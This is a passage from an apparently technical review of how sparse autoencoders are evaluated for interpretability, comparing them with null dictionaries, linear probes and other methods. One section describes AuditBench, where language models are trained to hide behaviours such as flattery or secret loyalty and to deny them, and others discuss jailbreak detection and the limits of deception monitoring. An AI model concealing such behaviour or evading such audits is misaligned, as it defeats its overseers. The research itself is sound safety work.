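
The other way to check a score is to use data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match how the data was generated.

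When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The researchers then made the feature frequencies more realistic, ranging from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can get a good average by learning those and approximating the rest.

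This is a hard test, perhaps harder than real activations. The data had 100 dimensions. By the estimate that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use, unique codes for 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 20 × ln(160), or 101 dimensions, and their simulations suggest about twice as many. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions could still be found, and suggests that the other three designs failed in training rather than because the data lacked the information.

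Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active. Some features are correlated, and some can occur only with a parent. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, but their latents detected the true features with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the true labels.

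Matching pursuit, a slower design that picks latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, it explained more of the variance but recovered the true features less well. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

It is still unclear which design recovers features best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK ranked first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK, and the two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery. Both found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, even when the data are built so that every feature is a direction.

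### Three partly random dictionaries

For real activations, where nobody knows the features, Korznikov and colleagues built three null versions of the autoencoder:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder again trains as usual.
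- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows are random and never change. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents. Apart from reconstruction, the scores follow SAEBench, a widely used set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues assembled. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked its main quality tests by scoring one Gemma dictionary five times with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest gap between two single scores that is unlikely to be scoring noise:

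| Test | What researchers do | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Find the latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and use it to classify new text | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | Ask one language model to describe a latent and another to predict from the description where it fires | 0.016 |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | Change latents so that the model gets one fact about a city or person wrong but keeps the others | 0.004 |
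| Spurious correlation removal | Train a classifier on biased data, such as text where all doctors are male, then switch off latents for gender and see whether the bias shrinks | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and check that classifiers for other professions still work | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the first three. In their main results, the null versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and trained dictionaries scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. Guessing would score 0.5 on interpretability and probing, so on those two measures the null versions kept about nine-tenths of the trained dictionaries' advantage over guessing.

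These figures take the best null version for each test, and no single version did that well on all of them. The fuller results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, are:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
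| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The abstract's claim that the null versions match trained dictionaries is too strong. Across all layers and designs, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the gaps that weren't significant could also be real. Still, anyone who saw only a probing score of 0.69 would probably have taken it as evidence of a good dictionary.

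The causal editing scores on the other two layers are of little use for comparing the fully trained dictionaries with null versions. RAVEL averages how often the edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The fully trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on those layers, so a null version whose edits did nothing would score almost as well.

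### How random the random dictionaries are

A soft-frozen direction can move further than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. Suppose a direction starts at w₀ and there is a useful feature direction f perpendicular to it, as two random directions in 2,304 dimensions nearly are. Training can move the direction to

w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6f

which still satisfies the rule but has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of falling within the allowed distance of a given feature. That rules out exact alignment, but partial alignment could be enough for causal editing.

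The paper's own results suggest that letting the directions move improves causal editing. When the required cosine similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with frozen directions drawn uniformly at random it fell to 0.56. Probing scores changed little across the same three conditions, at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.67.

Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder train the encoder freely, so their high scores don't come from random firing patterns. The frozen decoder in the table also reflected the data, because the researchers drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for these tests. It scored 0.64 on probing, and about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

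That is still well above guessing, because two kinds of text usually have different average activations, and almost any direction, even a random one, separates them a little. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with the difference between the averages, roughly four times the typical value. Sparse probing picks the best latent, so some of a large dictionary's score comes from its size alone.

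Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training is "lazy", meaning that directions stay close to their random starting points. After 5% of one training run, most directions had barely moved, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. However, directions can keep changing after reconstruction has settled. In a small arithmetic transformer described in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction settled within 20 passes through the data, while agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

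### Weak scores and good dictionaries

If a random dictionary and a trained one get the same score, the trained one may be no better, or the test may be too weak to detect the difference. Chanin examined the second possibility with synthetic data. Sparse probing tracked the true quality of dictionaries fairly well, but with 16 latents nearly every trained dictionary scored above 0.99 on single features, even though the dictionaries' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

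Spurious correlation removal did worse, ranking a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones at a standard setting. On Gemma, scores on this test and on targeted probe perturbation often fell as training continued. We would therefore learn little about a trained dictionary if a null version beat it on either test.

Some scores do distinguish trained autoencoders from random controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders for the image model CLIP with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. Scores for how well latents match human-labelled concepts dropped sharply for both controls. Another common score hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

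It also helps to know how well a good dictionary could do. To estimate this, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a supervised dictionary for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". For each name in each role, they averaged the activations over sentences with that name and subtracted the overall average. With latents from some autoencoders trained on the same kind of sentence, they could edit the names and their order about as well as with the supervised dictionary. This is good evidence for those latents, but only on one narrow task where researchers already knew which variables the model uses.

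Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders, and recommend running the three null versions alongside any new design. This seems right, but outperforming the null versions wouldn't be enough to show that a design had found the features. Explained variance separated trained from random dictionaries in every comparison on real activations, yet in the synthetic test it was 71% for dictionaries that had missed over 90% of the features.

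### When recovery is possible

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an autoencoder should recover the true features at all. They studied a simplified version with the same weights in the encoder and decoder, no biases and no L1 penalty. If W holds the true directions and x the true strengths, they prove that for certain regular arrangements W itself is a best possible dictionary. The latents then have strengths

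z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Latent activations can be wrong even when the directions are right. For example, if three directions are 120 degrees apart and their true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first latent gets 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3 and the other two get zero.

In another of their examples, one feature has its own dimension and a strength of 0.5, while two others point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite pair mostly cancels, so the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the strongest latent represents the weakest feature.

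Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear as the chance of each feature being active approaches zero, because almost every input then has at most one active feature. Making each feature rare isn't enough if there are many features. In the synthetic test with equal frequencies, each feature was active on only 0.6% of inputs, but about 20 were active at once. The theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary autoencoders, whose separate encoder weights and thresholds can remove some of the interference. As a partial remedy, the researchers give less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features.

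The design of the encoder also limits which concepts a latent can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares the regions of activation space in which latents fire under different encoders. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which lets it separate concepts by angle.

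Suppose three concepts lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees in a plane, with strengths between 1 and 3. A ReLU latent that fires on every case of the middle concept must also fire on some strong cases of a neighbor, because no straight line separates the middle concept from both neighbors. A TopK autoencoder with one active latent per input can give each concept its own latent, but its fixed k fits badly if one concept occupies a single direction and another occupies a plane.

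Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder that allows for both kinds of concept, and it found concepts that the standard designs missed. They argue that no single design will suit every model. So if a dictionary has no latent for a concept, the model may still represent that concept in a shape that the dictionary's encoder can't pick out.

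## Latents as detectors and as tools of discovery: tests against simpler methods

Besides comparing a dictionary with random ones, researchers can use it for a task that people already do with other methods, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare the results. A latent that represents a concept the model uses should detect that concept even in text unlike any the researchers have examined.

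### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison in the forum post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. A linear probe can use every direction in the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training prompts. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few latents to ignore such patterns and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

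They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts from two public collections, one harmful and one harmless. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The score was the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

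They suspected that the dictionary lacked latents for chat, because its training text contained none of the model's own replies. Training new dictionaries on chat data worked about as well as continuing to train the old ones on it. They chose to continue training the old ones, but this closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probes' own prompts to the training data made no significant difference.

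Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents. The table shows how much AUC these probes lost compared with probes on the original activations:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

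With the original dictionary, the loss was about 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. Anyone who had tested the reconstruction only on familiar prompts would have thought it almost lossless for this purpose. (Some of the loss may come from the probe settling on a worse direction, not from information missing in the reconstruction.)

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in the discussion under the post that even a perfect dictionary might not have outperformed simpler methods. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers rather than autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had also come to doubt their original reasoning, because harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and latents for accidental patterns might be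 as easy to select as the relevant ones. The objection seems right about the sparse probes. It applies less to the lower score on reconstructed activations, because a dictionary with no reconstruction error would have given the probe the same activations and so the same score.

The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this experiment, other groups' negative results, known faults such as absorption, and the small number of convincing successes. The researchers still expected dictionaries to be useful for some purposes, such as investigating puzzling behavior, but no longer expected them to transform the field.

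### More than a hundred datasets

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 binary classification datasets, with tasks such as recognizing basketball players' names or front-page headlines. For each dataset, they found the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on up to 128 of them. They compared these classifiers with five standard kinds trained on the raw activations.

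With so many methods, some latent-based classifier will score best on some datasets by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each dataset before seeing the test data, as someone would have to in practice. They picked the method with the best validation score and measured it on the test set, once with latent-based classifiers among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a latent-based classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these classifiers among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

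Latents brought no meaningful average gain when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. They did no better on Llama 3.1 8B. Latents might have been expected to help more when data are poor, since they offer ready-made concepts that a classifier would otherwise have to learn.

The follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post. One of the experiments shows that latents can look better than they are when compared with a weak rival. When the latent-based classifier could use every token of a prompt and its rival only the last one, the share of datasets on which latents won rose from 2% to 20%. When the rival could also use every token, the share fell to 9%.

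The researchers also built eight test sets that differed in kind from the training data, for example by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Classifiers on raw activations generally performed better on these sets. One task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on the English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations. The researchers then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent responded most to the English version and not at all to the French one.

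The description was accurate for the English prompts but too broad. "The English phrase 'living room'" would fit the results better. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did fire on other languages. We can't tell from a high score in English whether a latent fires only on English or on other languages too.

### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of latents in Gemma Scope, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote examples with and without each concept. The detection test included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

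For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another model rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any criterion made the overall score zero.

The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B:

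| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |

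Bad labels explain much of the poor detection. A latent chosen for its label scored 0.695, but one chosen with labelled examples scored 0.917. Wu and colleagues agree that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, which doesn't use the model's activations. Choosing a latent that detected the concept better didn't improve steering.

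In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents differently. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag posts by topic, so they looked for latents that fire often on posts with a given tag and seldom on others, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. With these labels, steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA's score for several topics, although prompting was still better. Most of the improvement remained when they chose latents by where the latents fire, without checking their effect on the output, which suggests that for these latents the label predicted the effect.

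This is good evidence that some latents steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents and kept the concepts that matched them best, whereas someone who needs to control a particular concept can't choose it by how well a latent matches it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is useful mainly in research, as a way to check labels.

### The same latent on different datasets

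Answerability, meaning whether a model has what it needs to answer a question, is more abstract than a phrase or a topic. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They searched with 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a standard dataset in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They then tested the best latents on four other kinds of question:

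- IDK, which has short passages and questions much like SQuAD's
- BoolQ, where the questions have yes-or-no answers
- equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a named person, who is either a celebrity or has a made-up name

On SQuAD, the best latents at layer 31 were correct about 80% of the time, and a linear probe about 90%. Several of the latents did well on the equations. A few matched the linear probe on IDK and worked fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. When the researchers searched for latents with BoolQ instead of SQuAD, transfer was generally much worse.

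The dictionary did contain a latent for each dataset that was right more than 80% of the time, but at layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities weren't the ones that the SQuAD search had found. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual way of finding a latent can fail even when a suitable one exists.

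These results bear on the requirement that a latent keep its meaning on every input. If the latent found on SQuAD meant "this question can't be answered", it should separate the classes in all five datasets. It may instead have a fixed but narrower meaning, such as a mismatch between question and passage, which coincides with answerability on SQuAD, or it may respond to different things in different kinds of text. Only the second would violate the requirement, and we can't tell from the transfer scores which is true. To find out, researchers could state the narrower meaning and use it to predict where the latent will fire on a new dataset.

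The distinction hardly matters to someone using the latent as a monitor, because they would rely on its label, which is wrong on BoolQ either way. Linear probes have the same weakness, since their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot with the sample of SQuAD questions used for training. But a linear probe is only a classifier for labelled examples, and researchers don't usually claim that it has found one of the model's own units.

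Researchers had met the same problem with neurons before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier Google language model, by finding the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each dataset suggested a clear label, but the labels were unrelated. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with dates, and those from novels showed characters taking objects out of pockets or bags.

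Suppose a unit's activation is a + b, where a is high for questions about songs, b is high for sentences that begin with a date, and each is zero otherwise. The unit looks like a perfect detector of song questions in a collection of questions where none begins with a date, and like an equally good detector of dates in an encyclopedia with no song questions. More examples from the same collection would only increase confidence in the wrong label.

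Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of sentences. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which collection a sentence came from, so the collections occupied different regions of activation space. The researchers distinguish global concept directions, which mean the same thing everywhere, from dataset-level ones, which are meaningful only in the region where one dataset lies, and they found evidence of both. In 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only about 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, roughly twice what unrelated trends would produce.

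Two annotators found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron and in 82% of the sets furthest along a random direction, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

Sparse autoencoders should reduce this problem, because they aim to separate a and b into two latents, and researchers train them on broader text than any one of these collections. The Arabic and DNA latents also passed much stricter tests than a reading of ten sentences. For most latents, though, the label still comes from examples in one body of text.

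### Concepts that nobody specified

All of these tests start with a known concept and measure how well a method detects or produces it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline but have no particular theory. A linear probe can't help much, because training it requires labelled examples of a concept the researcher hasn't thought of yet.

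An earlier study by Movva and colleagues did this for headlines in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent whole texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent.
4. Label headlines directly for the described concept and test whether it predicts clicks.

The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than older ways of analysing text or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful. When researchers applied it to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, they found that people often preferred toxic answers. In a study of rhyming couplets, researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word. They then confirmed by intervention that the model was planning ahead.

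The last of the four steps matters most for the defence. Once someone has named the concept, they can check the texts for it without using the latent, so a latent that misses many examples can still lead to a true finding, even though it would make a poor detector. This explains how dictionaries could fail in the comparisons above and still be useful, and it fits the evidence well.

The negative studies also include cases where latents helped researchers find problems in datasets. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent whose activations seemed to conflict with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical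 and ungrammatical sentences. When they had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority judgment differed from the original label for 25% of them.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the mislabelled sentences with logistic regression. Researchers therefore need to test dictionaries against simple methods in discovery as much as in detection. Dictionaries also take a lot of compute to train, whereas methods that only query the model need no such training.

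Marks thinks discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He sees more value in correcting a model when no data can separate the wanted behavior from the unwanted. For example, if a profession classifier has learned to rely on gender, someone could use the latents' labels to find the ones for gender and switch them off, without any examples that separate gender from profession. On the dataset where his team tried this, deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder cases, but he still thinks few other methods could be applied to them at all. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, since people could put the effort into collecting better data instead.

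### Audits of models with hidden behaviors

Discovery matters most for safety when a model has a fault that nobody knows to look for. Researchers can test methods of discovery by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking an auditor to find it. In one such exercise, run by Marks and his colleagues, latents at first seemed to be the best tool for part of the work, but semantic search, which finds texts by similarity of meaning, later proved to be a strong competitor. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realized.

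In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of this test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behavior. An AI agent then questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It repeated the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

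The agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue. The sparse autoencoder tool ran the audited model on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 strongest latents at each token and removed tokens where the latents had no common theme. It gave little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that read or change activations, including one that describes them in words, helped with the easier models.

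This is evidence about how useful a dictionary is to one particular agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could reveal useful evidence and still not help, because the agent used them too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A human expert might have done better with the same lists. The choice of prompts could also matter, because a latent linked to a rare behavior may not fire on general questions. But an auditor who doesn't know the behavior can't choose prompts to suit it, so a practical tool has to overcome this problem.

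### What a lead needs and what a guarantee needs

A latent used for discovery only has to suggest something worth checking. Suppose that a latent fires on 30% of the headlines about some theme and on almost nothing else. As a detector, it would miss the other 70%. But someone who read the headlines it fires on would probably notice the theme, and could then label all the headlines for that theme without using the latent.

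A hypothesis drawn from one set of headlines has to be checked on new data. Even if none of 10,000 latents had any connection with clicks, about 500 would pass a significance test at the 5% level. Showing that the model itself uses the concept also requires an intervention, as in the study of rhymes.

A reviewer who sees no deception latent fire can't guarantee that the model isn't planning to deceive anyone without knowing that the dictionary is complete and that at least one such latent fires whenever the model is planning deception. Successful discoveries provide little evidence of either. A search could find the same ten real concepts whether the dictionary has missed none or thousands. Marks had treated latents as a kind of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and was content with that, but he grants that people who hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account have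 good reason to be disappointed.

Linear probes aren't guaranteed to catch every harmful prompt either. If a detector catches all of 3,000 harmful prompts, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, but only among prompts drawn in the same way, and an attacker will look for a different kind. The same limit applies to the labels in a complete dictionary, which was supposed to avoid it, because researchers learn what each latent means by testing it on a sample of inputs.

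## Familiar features in new combinations: why a fixed encoder can fail on unseen inputs

A text can be unfamiliar even when every concept in it is common. A jailbreak might hide a question about explosives in a bedtime story, and a model's training data could include plenty of both but never the two together. A dictionary that contained the model's features should handle such a text, because it would only have to add up the same directions in a new combination. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders can handle new combinations, using artificial data in which they controlled which features occurred together.

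### One step or many

Where a sparse autoencoder's encoder produces a code in one step, classical sparse coding keeps only the dictionary D and searches for the best code for each activation y. If strengths can't be negative, the best code is the one that minimises

½‖y − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

A standard way to find it is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts with every strength at zero and repeats three steps:

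1. Calculate what the current code misses, r = y − Dz.
2. Multiply r by each dictionary direction, and add η times the result to that direction's strength.
3. Subtract ηλ from every strength, and set any negative strength to zero.

The step size η has to be small enough for the process to settle. The triangle dictionary from the Background section gives a simple example. Its three unit directions are 120 degrees apart, so each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the other two. Let y = 2d₁ + d₂, η = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, so step 3 subtracts 0.05.

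In the first iteration, the code is zero and r = y. The products with the three directions are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, −1 + 1 = 0 and −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. Halving them gives 0.75, 0 and −0.75, and step 3 turns these into (0.70, 0, 0).

In the second iteration, r = 1.3d₁ + d₂, and the products are 0.8, 0.35 and −1.15. Adding half of each to the old code gives (1.10, 0.175, −0.575), and step 3 turns this into (1.05, 0.125, 0).

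The first iteration missed feature 2 because feature 1 points partly away from d₂ and cancelled feature 2's contribution along that direction. Once the code accounted for some of feature 1, the iterations detected feature 2. Further iterations approach (1.8, 0.8, 0), which falls short of the true code, (2, 1, 0), because the L1 penalty always causes shrinkage.

FISTA, a faster version, gives the code some momentum. Before each iteration, it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change:

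q = z + m(z − previous z)

It then applies the same three steps to q instead of z. The multiplier m starts at zero and grows toward 1.

The first iteration of ISTA multiplies the activation by a matrix, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU, as does a sparse autoencoder's encoder. Training can find better weights than ISTA's, but the encoder has no further iterations to correct errors in its code. Researchers call the resulting difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

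### A pair that never occurred in training

The smallest version of the test has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. In training, feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3. Features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data.

The triangle shows how an encoder can fail here even with a perfect dictionary. To read feature 1 correctly beside feature 2, the encoder's first row must give 1 on d₁ and 0 on d₂. The three directions add up to zero, so the same row has to give −1 on d₃. Latent 1 therefore computes

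ReLU(z₁ − z₃)

This is right on all the training data. When features 1 and 2 are active, z₃ is zero, and when features 2 and 3 are active, the ReLU correctly returns zero. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, latent 1 is zero, and so is latent 3 for the same reason. ISTA still finds the right latents for this new pair, converging to (0.8, 0, 0.8) with the usual shrinkage.

Even in training, latent 2 can't be correct on every input, because no single encoder row gives the right value for feature 2 alongside each of the other two features. More generally, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with one linear layer and a non-linearity can't recover every sparse code if two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions. This holds even when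 the codes are unique.

A linear probe fails in a similar way. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use z₁ > ½ as a stand-in for a safety threshold. In the triangle, a probe that is perfect in training checks whether z₁ − z₃ is above ½. If the strengths of the new pair are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe catches only a quarter of the cases above the threshold. It never raises a false alarm, so its output would give no sign of a problem. They also calculate the accuracy for other angles, and in their setting all the errors are again misses.

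Making the encoder more powerful with an extra hidden layer can make its latents easier to interpret, but it doesn't help with new combinations. O'Neill and colleagues trained such an encoder on GPT-2, and its latents had a median interpretability score (F1) of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary autoencoder. This is some evidence against the worry of Bricken and colleagues that stronger methods would find things the model doesn't use, though a description can fit a latent well whether or not the model uses that latent. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer in the three-feature test, the autoencoder recovered the training pairs almost perfectly but still got the new pair completely wrong, representing that pair's activations with combinations from training.

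### How many dimensions a single step needs

Two dimensions are very few, and with more of them the directions interfere less. The figures of 920 and 20,000 dimensions in the Background section come from two formulas for n features with k active at once. For a million features with a hundred active, they give

k ln(n/k) = 100 × 9.2 ≈ 920

(k² / ln k) × ln(n/k) = 2,170 × 9.2 ≈ 20,000

The first applies to methods such as FISTA, and the second applies to reading each feature with a linear function. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear reading needs at least this many dimensions, up to a constant factor. Both results cover every possible combination of k features.

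The square comes from worst-case interference. At a width of 4,096, which is typical for a transformer, two random directions overlap by about 1/64. With a hundred features active at strength 1, some overlaps are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel and typically leave an error of about 0.16 in the reading of any one feature. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the error would be about 1.5, which is larger than the feature itself. A linear reading can therefore work well on nearly every input and still fail badly on particular combinations of features.

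Garg and colleagues show that even with a bias and a ReLU, the number of dimensions needed still grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. An ordinary autoencoder's non-linear encoder therefore has the same limit as a set of linear probes. The proof treats each latent separately, so it doesn't directly cover TopK, where latents compete. If we set the unknown constants to one, one-step reading can recover a million features from 4,096 dimensions only if fewer than about 40 are active at once. Per-input inference could handle more than 500, or about 250 with the constant of two that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in simulations.

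Linear probes can still be useful. The limit applies to reading all million features, and a model could easily keep a few important ones free of interference. The linear probe for harmful requests, which scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, may detect one of these features.

### From three features to ten thousand

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then ran the test with 50 to 10,000 features, ten of them active at a time. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during testing. Those second-half features had also appeared in training, but in other combinations. A simple classifier predicted from each method's codes whether feature 1 was above ½.

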